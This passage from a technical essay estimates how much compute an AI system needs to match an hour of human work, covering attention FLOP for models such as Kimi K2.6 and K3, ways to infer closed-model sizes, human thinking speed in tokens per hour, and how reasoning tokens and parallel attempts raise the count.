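where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The model can multiply the new query by Wᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent vector, without expanding any of them. A similar step handles the values.

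The latent vectors, however, are longer than the keys and values they replace. The score now runs over 512 + 64 = 576 numbers instead of 192, and the weighted sum over 512 instead of 128. Together that is 1,088 instead of 320, which raises the attention term 3.4-fold to 8.5 million FLOP per token of context. (Epoch AI puts the increase at roughly four times, or nearer three with the position numbers included.) Counting the latent vector only once is an easy mistake that makes the term about half as large as it should be. In prefill, the model expands each token's latent vector just once, using compute already included in 2N, and can then use the shorter keys and values.

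The table gives the cost of one token in K2.6, in billions of FLOP.

| Tokens of context | Weights | Attention, prefill | Total, prefill | Attention, decode | Total, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 2.5 | 67 | 8.5 | 72 |
| 25,000 | 64 | 62 | 126 | 212 | 276 |
| 128,000 | 64 | 320 | 384 | 1,087 | 1,151 |

During decoding, attention takes as much compute as the weights at about 7,500 tokens of context. The 2N estimate is close enough for short exchanges, but at 128,000 tokens it understates the compute per token by a factor of 18. This error is as large as many of the disagreements over how many tokens an hour of work takes.

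The prefill figures are for the last token of the input. When the model processes 128,000 tokens from the beginning, the average token has 64,000 tokens before it and takes 224 billion FLOP, compared with 384 billion for the last token.

*Kimi K2* states that doubling K2's heads from 64 to 128 would raise inference FLOP by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. K2 has the same number of layers and heads as K2.6, so this figure is a check on the formula. The formula also gives 83% for prefill, because attention makes up 320 of the 384 billion FLOP. Counting the additional weights that those heads need would make it about 86%. In decode the increase would be 94%. Doubling the heads improved the model's accuracy at predicting text by only 0.5% to 1.2% in Moonshot AI's tests, so the company settled on 64, half as many as in DeepSeek-V3.

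### Sparse and linear attention

Several models released in 2026 don't attend to every earlier token in every layer, so the formula above gives too high a figure for them.

**Linear attention** replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In one version, Kimi Delta Attention, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the model looks up what the table holds under each new token's key, compares this with the new value, and writes in the difference, while older information gradually fades. This takes the same compute for the millionth token as for the thousandth.

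K3 uses this method in 69 of its 93 layers and full latent attention in the other 24. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes, its predecessor used full attention in every layer. SemiAnalysis estimates that a linear head needs about 7 × D² FLOP to decode a token, where D is the size of the head. K3 has 96 heads of size 128 in each layer, so its linear layers take

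7 × 128² × 96 × 69 ≈ 0.76 billion FLOP,

which is negligible next to the 208 billion for its weights. Only the 24 full layers belong in the attention term. If their heads have the dimensions listed in K3's configuration file, which match K2.6's, each token of context adds 1.5 million FLOP in prefill and 5.0 million in decode.

Comparing models by active parameters alone can be misleading. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.6, and with a short context it uses more than three times as much compute per token. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the two use about the same amount per token in prefill, at 397 billion FLOP for K3 and 384 billion for K2.6. In decode, K3 uses less, at 850 billion FLOP per token compared with 1,151 billion for K2.6.

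**Sparse attention** keeps a record of the earlier text but reads only part of it. DeepSeek's V4 models combine two methods. In some layers the model compresses the cache and a small component, the indexer, selects the entries most relevant to the new token. In others it compresses the cache much further and reads all of it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the numbers for V4-Flash, which selects 512 entries in 21 layers and reads a cache compressed 128 to 1 in another 20. With a million tokens of context, a new token reads

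21 × 512 + 20 × 1,000,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 167,000 entries,

while full attention in all 41 layers would read 41 million.

The FLOP fall by much less than this. The indexer has to score all the candidates before choosing among them, so its work still grows with the context, and multiplying by the weights takes as many FLOP as before. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, although it has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10%.

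K3.1 Pro combines both approaches. 问舟 reports that Moonshot AI replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones, so K3.1 Pro should need less compute than K3 with long contexts. If so, the formula for K3 gives an upper limit on K3.1 Pro's FLOP per token.

### Inferring the size of a closed model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so N has to be estimated for these. In its 2025 calculation of OpenAI's digital workforce, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, and so needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Outsiders can look for clues to a model's size in its price, speed and abilities. They can test each clue on Moonshot AI's models, whose sizes are known.

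A model's active parameters can be estimated from its price, since a larger model costs more to run. K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters and cost $4 per million output tokens. If price rises in proportion to active parameters, K3, which cost $15, would have 120 billion, and K3.1 Pro, which costs $10 according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, would have 80 billion. Both have 104 billion, so the method works fairly well within one company. But the two estimates differ by 40 billion even though K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains. The cheaper attention may account for some of the price cut.

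Other prices depend even less on size. 邹's *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that a high-speed version of K3.1 Pro costs twice as much for the same intelligence. DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4.1 Flash at busy times as at quiet ones, so an estimate of the model's size based on its price would double at busy times. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) calculates that a million tokens of input and a million of output cost $12 with K3.1 Pro, which is 16 times the price of V4.1 Flash at quiet times and eight times its price at busy ones.

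When comparing prices between companies, the largest unknown is the profit margin. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much as K2.6 per output token, which at face value implies 240 billion active parameters. But Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin is half its price, while Moonshot AI sells K2.6 close to cost. That would lower the estimate to 120 billion, and an 80% margin would lower it to 48 billion. Epoch AI concludes only that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6. The cost of serving a model also depends on its total parameters and on how many users share the chips, so knowing the margin would still not be enough to determine the model's size.

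**Output speed** can be a very misleading guide to a model's active parameter count. In decode the chips must read the active weights for every new token, so a smaller model should generate tokens faster on the same hardware. But Epoch AI found Kimi K2.6 running at about 35 tokens a second on Moonshot AI's own service in the spring, while Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 77. If speed were inversely proportional to size, scaling from K2.6 would give K3.1 Pro about 15 billion active parameters, a seventh of the true number. The high-speed version is two to three times faster still, which would imply five to seven billion.

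A company can make any model faster by spreading it over more chips, serving fewer users on each chip, or drafting several tokens ahead with a smaller model. Speed therefore depends on how the company chose to serve the model as well as on how much compute the model needs per token. GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second, about the same as K2.6, although its price suggests that it is much larger.

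**Comparison with open models.** Another method is to assume that a closed model is about as large as an open-weight model of similar ability. K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which would give GPT-5 about 32 billion active parameters, below Epoch AI's range. But K2.6 appeared eight months later, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of a model of a given size. According to 虎嗅网, K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3 but scores about 55 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, up from about 44. Comparing a closed model with a newer open one therefore tends to underestimate the closed model's size.

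Ability also depends on how many tokens a model uses. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash, at its highest reasoning effort, performs about as well on reasoning tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, but it needs a larger thinking budget than V4-Pro to get comparable results. A small N can come with a large T, so both numbers in a labour estimate should come from the same model at the same setting. Combining V4-Flash's parameters with a larger model's token count would give a compute estimate lower than either model needs to do the work.

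The comparison is more useful between models from the same period. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 100 billion active parameters are therefore enough for that level of performance on this test, but the closed models could be several times larger, or smaller and better trained. For a leading closed model of late 2026, 100 billion is a reasonable central guess, and Epoch AI's range of 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5 is a reasonable spread around it. The true figure could still fall outside that range, since none of the three clues rules out a much larger model.

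A closed model's attention design is as uncertain as its size. Epoch AI's estimate of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token for GPT-5 covers only the weights. If GPT-5's attention resembled K2.6's, writing a token with 25,000 tokens of context would take another 212 billion FLOP. That would raise the range to about 310 to 810 billion, roughly tripling the low end.

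## Estimating tokens from the speed of human thought

The other input to the formula is T, the number of tokens in an hour of work. The quickest way to estimate it involves no AI system at all. It assumes that people think in words, takes the number of words that pass through someone's mind in a minute, and converts them to tokens. The usual rate is 380 words a minute, and a word averages about 1.33 tokens, so

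380 × 1.33 × 60 ≈ 30,000 tokens an hour,

or about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI divided OpenAI's estimated output of 19 trillion tokens a day by this 240,000 to get its figure of 80 million digital workers.

The argument has four premises:

- people think in words;
- the words come at a known rate;
- a token from a model does as much work as a token of human thought;
- people think for the whole of their working time.

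### Where 380 words a minute comes from

The figure probably entered AI forecasting through Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a forecast of language models' abilities in 2030. Steinhardt collected five human rates. People talk at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow sped-up speech at about 400. The other two come from an experiment on inner speech, in which a researcher named Korba timed people while they silently solved verbal problems and then asked what words they had used. People think more in fragments than in full sentences. The fragments came at 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 when expanded into full sentences.

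Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the five numbers lay between 300 and 400. The choice rests partly on reading and listening speeds and partly on what people remembered of their thoughts after short puzzles, not on observing anyone through a day's work.

The expanded figure of 4,200 words a minute probably measures how long it takes to explain a thought to someone else, not the speed of thought. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) had 20 adults make up sentences, some aloud and some silently, and time themselves. The silent sentences were only slightly faster, which suggests that full sentences pass through the mind at close to talking speed.

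Steinhardt converted words to tokens using OpenAI's ratio of four tokens to three words, but suspected that 3:2 or even 2:1 was more realistic. Those ratios would raise T to about 34,000 or 46,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

He used the rate to convert training compute into years of work. The compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have been enough to run it for 9×10^11 forward passes. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thinking around the clock, or about 15,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

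### Other human rates

Other forecasters have chosen different speeds. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series on the near future of AI, assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He calls this a rough order of magnitude and invites readers to consider their own internal monologue. That speed is 75 words a minute, less than half the speed of talking. It gives 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, the same number that Epoch AI assumes for one day.

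Aschenbrenner estimates that the AI chips of 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He divides this by 6,000 tokens an hour per person to get roughly 200 million human-equivalent researchers working day and night (the exact quotient is 167 million). Using 30,000 tokens an hour instead would give 33 million, a fifth as many.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that people think faster. In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing, Dean (2025) equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks 10 words a second. Elsewhere he treats 230 tokens a second as about 20 times human speed, which gives a slightly lower estimate of 41,000 tokens an hour.

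Typing, talking and reading are easier to measure than thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a speed of 120 words a minute for an advanced typist. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give 238 words a minute for silent reading of non-fiction, from a meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. The table converts all these rates at 1.33 tokens a word.

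| Basis | Words a minute | Tokens an hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's internal monologue | 75 | 6,000 | Assumption |
| Typing from a manuscript | 120 | 9,600 | Measurement |
| Talking | 160 | 12,800 | Measurement |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 19,000 | Measurement |
| Inner speech, in flashes of words | 380 | 30,400 | Laboratory estimate |
| Davidson's 10 tokens a second | 450 | 36,000 | Assumption |
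| *AI 2027*'s 10 words a second | 600 | 48,000 | Assumption |
| Inner speech, expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 336,000 | Laboratory estimate |

Excluding the last row, the figures span a factor of eight, and the lowest and highest are both among the three assumptions. Typing speed is also an overestimate of a worker's pace, because copying a page is much faster than composing one.

### Thinking without words

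People produce less inner speech than a steady 380 words a minute. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies it by giving people a beeper that sounds at random and having them note what was going on in their minds. He avoids asking them directly whether they have an inner voice, because the question tends to produce one. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, he compares asking directly to opening a refrigerator and concluding that the light is always on.

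When researchers sample people's experience at random moments, people report inner speech about 20% of the time on average, according to *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*. Among young adults, the share ranges from 0% to 75% from person to person, according to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*.

If a person thinks in words for only a fifth of each hour, at 380 words a minute, T is about 6,000, which happens to match Aschenbrenner's guess. The samples come from daily life, and the share of time spent in inner speech may be higher at work. But for a person at the bottom of the range, the calculation gives a T of zero, which would imply that an AI system could do that person's job without any computation. Two colleagues can do the same work with very different amounts of inner speech, yet an AI system would need the same compute to replace either of them.

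Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with less inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhyme. The two groups did not differ in their ability to switch between tasks, although earlier research had linked this skill to talking oneself through the switch.

Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. People with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to use language, but according to Xie and Alanwar's review, they can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people are thinking.

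Words help people solve some problems. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* cites an experiment in which interrupting young adults' inner speech disrupted their problem-solving. The evidence is more mixed for logical reasoning. *Inner Speech*, a review of the research, reports that verbal memory helps people keep track of premises, particularly when the premises come one after another. But a verbal distraction generally impairs people's reasoning no more than a spatial one, such as tapping out a pattern.

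If the word rate is only a proxy for mental work of all kinds, the objection about wordless thought no longer applies, but then there is no reason to equate an hour of that work with 30,000 tokens rather than some other number.

### Ten bits a second

Thought can be measured in bits whether or not it is verbal. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second.

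The main example is a typist who types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister explained this result another way in an interview with The Transmitter. The typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking out one of them takes about 10 yes-or-no answers, since 2^10 = 1,024.

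Activities without typing or talking give similar rates. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits a second, top-level Tetris about 7, and memorising strings of ones and zeros about 5.

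Zheng and Meister's table also contains higher rates of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects over half a second, and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The figure for speech depends on ignoring context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of an English conversation was, given the words before it, and found a rate of about 13 bits a second.

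A five-character word carries about five bits and a token about 3.75, so Zheng and Meister's headline figure of 10 bits a second is 9,600 tokens an hour, the same as the typist's speed. At five bits a word, 380 words a minute is about 32 bits a second, three times the headline figure but within their range for reading. The 10 words a second in *AI 2027* is 50 bits a second, the top of Zheng and Meister's table.

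Other scientists have mostly disputed how far the finding extends. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. That caveat matters a great deal for robots but very little for desk work. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measurements cover only choices that are made through a natural body and a fixed interface and that change the outcome of a particular task.

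This last point limits how useful the bit rate is for a labour estimate. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, as much as the typist produces in half a second. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of analysis before choosing the same move has also produced five bits. T has to include all 5,000 tokens, but we can't work out that number from the information in the move. Zheng and Meister don't explain the processing that the brain does between the senses, which take in about a billion bits a second, and behaviour, which carries a hundred-millionth as much.

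### A model's token and a person's

Even a perfect measurement of human thought would not show whether a model needs the same number of tokens, and that depends heavily on the work.

**Reading** converts to tokens most directly, because the person and the model take in the same words. At 238 words a minute, a person takes about seven hours to read a 100,000-word document. A model processes it as 133,000 tokens, or 19,000 for each hour of the person's time. This conversion doesn't hold if the person would have skimmed the document.

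Epoch AI notes that translation takes a model far fewer tokens than a human's thinking time would suggest. Suppose a translator produces 300 words an hour. To do an hour of that work, a model reads about 400 tokens and writes about 400. The thinking-speed method estimates 30,000 tokens for the same hour, so it overstates T almost 40-fold.

Models can also do some tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Woodruff et al., 2026) estimates that leading models have a 50% time horizon of about three minutes without a written chain of thought. At human thinking speed, three minutes is 1,500 tokens. The model uses only the tokens in the question and answer, though at a 50% success rate it would need about two attempts per success.

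**Spotting a visual fault**, by contrast, can take a model far more tokens than the speed of human thought suggests. An inspector may notice a cracked casing in half a second, which is about four tokens at 380 words a minute. If a model converts the photograph into 1,000 tokens, it uses about 240 times as many before it writes anything. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which models answered questions about an image without using it, so some attempts may waste even those tokens.

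**Finding a proof** could take a model more or fewer tokens than the thinking-speed method predicts. Suppose a proof takes a mathematician ten hours, which the method converts to 300,000 tokens, and each of the model's attempts takes 50,000. If the first attempt succeeds, the model needs a sixth of the predicted tokens. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, it needs an average of 5 million, about 17 times the prediction, not counting the compute needed to check the failed attempts.

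Epoch AI's other method suggests that GPT-5 uses roughly 3 to 30 times as many tokens on software tasks as human thinking speed implies. The one-to-one premise can therefore be off by a factor of 30 or more in either direction, much more than the eightfold disagreement over how fast people think.

Steinhardt saw part of this difficulty in 2023. He observed that models often produce finished writing, such as code or an argument with references, which people produce much more slowly than they think. But models were also wordy, so each word conveyed less, and he doubted that they could be as concise as people's inner speech. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that future models would use more tokens to think, but held that his figure of 100 tokens a minute already allowed for this, which is true only if models need no more tokens than people would for the same thinking.

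The premise also treats tokens from all models as equal. With T fixed at 30,000, and counting only the weights, an hour of work takes about 6.2×10^15 FLOP with Kimi K3.1 Pro and 7.8×10^14 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same chips could then support eight times as many workers with the smaller model, and a tiny model would give the largest workforce even if it could barely write a sentence. A smaller model often needs more tokens to do the same work, but an estimate based on human thinking speed uses the same number of tokens for every model.

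### Time at work and time spent thinking

The 240,000-token day assumes eight hours of uninterrupted thought about the job. The estimate counts 10,000 tokens for an engineer who spends 20 minutes waiting for a test to finish, when a model would have generated none. Someone copying a manuscript may be thinking about dinner at 380 words a minute, and the estimate counts those words as work too.

People also think about work when they are not at work, so the method can miss much of the thinking behind creative work. For example, METR did not count the roughly 500 hours that one NanoGPT contributor spent thinking about ideas, which would come to 15 million tokens.

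The method also assigns the same number of tokens to every hour of work, no matter who does it. A software repair is therefore estimated at 30,000 tokens if it takes a maintainer one hour and 120,000 if it takes a freelancer four, although a model would use the same number of tokens in both cases.

### Uses of the human rate

Human word rates are most useful for comparing how fast models run with how fast people think, which was also Steinhardt's purpose. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 8.4 tokens a second. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote at almost exactly that speed, and GPT-3.5 was about three times as fast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 77 tokens a second, is about nine times as fast as a person. Dean uses the same kind of multiple for the AI researchers in *AI 2027*.

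Such a multiple compares how fast a model writes with how fast a person thinks. The time each takes to finish the work also depends on how many words each needs. A model that writes nine times as fast as a person thinks but needs 18 times as many tokens takes twice as long.

Comparisons with reading speed are more reliable, because researchers have measured that speed and because both the reader and the model handle the same text. A person reads about 5.3 tokens a second, so K3.1 Pro writes almost 15 times as fast as a person reads. Reading an hour of its output would take nearly two working days. This ratio matters more than any estimate of thinking speed for a company that plans to have people review an AI system's reasoning.

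The rate can also supply a first guess at T for work that nobody has yet given to an AI system, but the range around it should be wide. The translation example used 800 tokens an hour and GPT-5's software work used as many as a million, so a reasonable range around 30,000 is 1,000 to 1 million. With 10^18 FLOP/s of useful compute and a model with 100 billion active parameters, the company could run between 18,000 and 18 million workers at human pace. Running the model on a few dozen real jobs and counting its tokens would narrow this range far more than a better measurement of human thought.

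## Allowing for reasoning tokens

Counting only the text a model returns misses most of its computation. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write long working notes before they answer. Each token in these notes takes a forward pass, just like a token in the answer. Providers often hide the notes or show only a summary, but charge for them at the output price. The number of output tokens billed is therefore a much better guide to T than the length of the answer.

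Reasoning tokens help because a forward pass does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic, however hard the problem is. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next pass. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested this on problems such as deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens rose in proportion to the size of the problem. On easier problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, models could do well without reasoning, and when they did reason, they wrote no more for a long list than for a short one.

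### How much of the output is hidden

The ratio of reasoning tokens to visible ones depends heavily on how long the answer has to be. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a model assessed 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It averaged 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case, depending on the prompt, and 1,000 to 1,300 visible ones, a ratio of about 1.3 to 3.5.

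The answer to a problem in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, is a single whole number below 1,000. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes two problems from the 2026 contest on which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, at low effort, used 755 and 1,627 output tokens to give a short final answer. If the visible part was about 10 tokens, the model used roughly 75 and 160 reasoning tokens per visible token. The same model had solved the problems in the same positions in the 2025 contest with only about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. Moon takes this as a sign that it may have remembered the answers. Token counts on problems in a model's training data can therefore be far too low.

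*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running models on seven benchmarks. Reasoning and answer tokens have the same price, and the remaining 5.3% also has to pay for the input, so the median implies at least 18 reasoning tokens for every visible one. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reasoning's share of the cost was 76.7% at high effort, or at least 3.3 reasoning tokens per visible token. At "xhigh", the next setting up, it was 85.5%, or at least 5.9.

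Reasoning can also use up the tokens needed for the answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and sometimes reached its 64,000-token limit before it finished answering. The visible text on those calls was at most 1,280 tokens, a ratio of nearly 50 reasoning tokens to one visible token.

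With ratios this varied, no single factor converts visible text into T, and it is safer to count all the output tokens directly.

### What the effort setting changes

Most providers let users choose how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, lists effort levels from "none" to "max" for OpenAI's models and from "low" to "max" for Claude. This setting changes T but not N.

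Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, measured the effect on 200 maths, coding and science problems. They chose problems on which the length of models' outputs varies widely, so the differences may be larger than in ordinary work. The last column of the table gives the extra tokens per extra problem solved at each setting.

| GPT-5.5's effort | Output tokens per problem | Problems solved | Extra tokens per extra problem solved |
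|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 26% | |
| Low | 1,603 | 75% | 2,700 |
| Medium | 4,692 | 86% | 28,000 |
| High | 10,018 | 88.5% | 213,000 |
| Xhigh | 13,271 | 90% | 217,000 |

These counts include both reasoning and answer tokens. If the visible answers stayed at 260 tokens, their length without reasoning, the model used about five reasoning tokens per visible token at low effort and 50 at xhigh. If the answers grew longer, the true ratios are lower.

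At xhigh, GPT-5.5 used more than eight times as many tokens as at low effort and solved a fifth more problems. A company could start every job at low effort and use xhigh only for the quarter that fail. Even if the retries used twice the xhigh average of 13,271 tokens, the total would be about 1,603 + 0.25 × 2 × 13,271 ≈ 8,200 tokens per problem, 38% less than using xhigh for everything. This assumes that the company can tell which answers are wrong.

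Other models show a similar pattern. *Exstill* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 4,600 tokens per AIME 2026 problem at an effort of 25 and 11,400 at 100. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, its GLM-5.3 used about 50,000 tokens per task at high effort and 75,000 at max, and its score rose from 31.4% to 34.5%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), GPT-5 used about four to five times as many tokens at high effort as at medium, and its score rose by two or three points to full marks.

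Wani and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 1.7 percentage points when reasoning effort rose from high to max, but that is only three or four of the 198 questions and could be chance. The difference between types of work is clearer. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as contest maths and programming, and least on tasks that mainly require knowing facts.

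### Parallel attempts and checks

Longer reasoning is only one of three ways to spend more tokens on a job. A system can also make several attempts in parallel and choose among them, or run extra passes to check an answer. All three fit into one formula:

T = I + k × (R + A) + C

where I is the input, R the reasoning and A the visible answer in one attempt, k the number of attempts, and C the tokens spent on choosing and checking. The input counts once because parallel attempts can share its KV cache. (In work with tools, models also reread earlier text at every step, which needs separate treatment.)

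Suppose a person spends an hour reading 2,000 tokens and writing a 2,000-token report. The model uses 18,000 reasoning tokens per attempt. To choose among five reports, it reads all five, which total 10,000 tokens, and writes 3,000 more. Each check of a report takes 10,000 tokens.

| Method | Calculation | T |
|---|---|---|
| Report without reasoning | 2,000 + 2,000 | 4,000 |
| One attempt with reasoning | 2,000 + 20,000 | 22,000 |
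| Five attempts, with the model choosing | 2,000 + 5 × 20,000 + 13,000 | 115,000 |
| The same, with two checks of the chosen report | 115,000 + 2 × 10,000 | 135,000 |

If a company has 10^18 FLOP/s of useful compute and a model with 100 billion active parameters, the first method, which counts only the input and the finished report, gives a workforce of 4.5 million at human pace. The last method gives about 133,000, so the first overestimates the workforce 34-fold.

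Parallel attempts multiply the reasoning tokens, because each attempt includes its own reasoning. Checks add a fixed amount if the system runs them only on the chosen report. If it instead checks all five reports twice and uses the checks to choose one, T rises to 202,000. When a smaller model does the checking, the total should be in FLOP rather than tokens, since a checker with a tenth of the active parameters uses about a tenth of the compute per token.

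The value of parallel attempts depends on how the system chooses among them. Suppose each attempt is independently right 60% of the time, and all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. A majority vote among five attempts is then right 68% of the time. A perfect check finds a correct answer 99% of the time, because it fails only when all five attempts are wrong. Both methods use the same number of tokens, apart from any used to choose the answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with real models on AIME problems, using a single set of outputs to compute the results of a majority vote and of "best-of-n", which picks the highest-rated answer.

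Better selection can also reduce k. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) favours attempts with a high share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the model's later layers. This method did at least as well as ordinary voting while using half the compute.

Voting among candidate answers works only when the answers can match exactly, as numbers can. For reports and most other office work, a person or a model has to read the candidates to choose one.

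The success rate and the token count have to come from the same procedure. If a model scores 80% by voting over five attempts, the tokens per accepted answer are the total for all five attempts divided by 0.8. Dividing one attempt's tokens by 0.8 would understate T fivefold.

### Trading size for length

Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that using ten times as much compute in training could cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, for the same strength. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra inference compute let a small language model beat one 14 times larger on maths problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of compute.

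A small model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a small model at high effort matching a larger one at low effort, but using more inference compute. On the medical tests in *Medmarks* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at high effort beat three models with 10 to 12 billion active parameters, though it has only about 5 billion. It would use more compute than they did only if it wrote more than about twice as many tokens.

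The results in *OckBench* for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family show how badly N alone can mislead. The FLOP figures here count only the weights.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per problem | Problems solved | FLOP per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,222 | 21.5% | 9.7×10^15 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 43,364 | 46% | 5.7×10^14 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 23,554 | 53.5% | 8.8×10^14 |
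| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,178 | 67.5% | 1.3×10^15 |

The 9-billion-parameter model has about half as many active parameters as the largest one, but it used seven times as much compute per solved problem. The model with only 3 billion active parameters used the least, so a larger model doesn't always save compute. The larger models also solved harder problems, which the smaller ones might not have solved however many tokens they used.

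DeepSeek's two V4 models differ much less in output length. At max effort, V4-Flash generated 15% more output than V4-Pro and solved slightly more problems (82.5% against 80%). V4-Flash has about a quarter of the active parameters, so it used less than a third of the compute.

To see what happens when size and length offset each other exactly, take a model with 100 billion active parameters that needs 300,000 tokens for an hour of work, and a successor with twice the parameters that needs half the tokens:

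- old model: 2 × 10^11 × 300,000 = 6×10^16 FLOP per human-hour;
- new model: 2 × (2×10^11) × 150,000 = 6×10^16 FLOP per human-hour.

With 10^18 FLOP/s, either model can supply 60,000 workers at human pace. Mistakenly combining the new model's T with the old model's N would give 120,000 workers, and combining the old model's T with the new model's N would give 30,000. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of N, so the new model, whose N is twice as large, takes four times as much compute to train.

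Compute grows faster than response length, because attention makes each new token draw on all the tokens before it. Kimi K2.6 averaged 42,243 tokens per problem on *OckBench*. Over a response of that length, attention raises the average compute per token from 64 billion to about 240 billion FLOP. Halving the response length would cut total compute by about two thirds, because the remaining tokens would also need less attention compute on average.

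### Newer models write less

Developers have recently cut the number of reasoning tokens sharply without losing much accuracy. On *OckBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used 28,582 tokens per problem and solved 84.5% of problems, while Opus 4.7 used 7,481 and solved 83%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index when both ran at max effort, though Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. On coding tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

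Part of the explanation is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better after pretraining (those with lower perplexity) can solve more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. Better pretraining should therefore reduce T for a given task, which makes old token counts unreliable for new models. But if the improvement comes from a larger N, each remaining token takes more compute, and the total saving may be small or zero.

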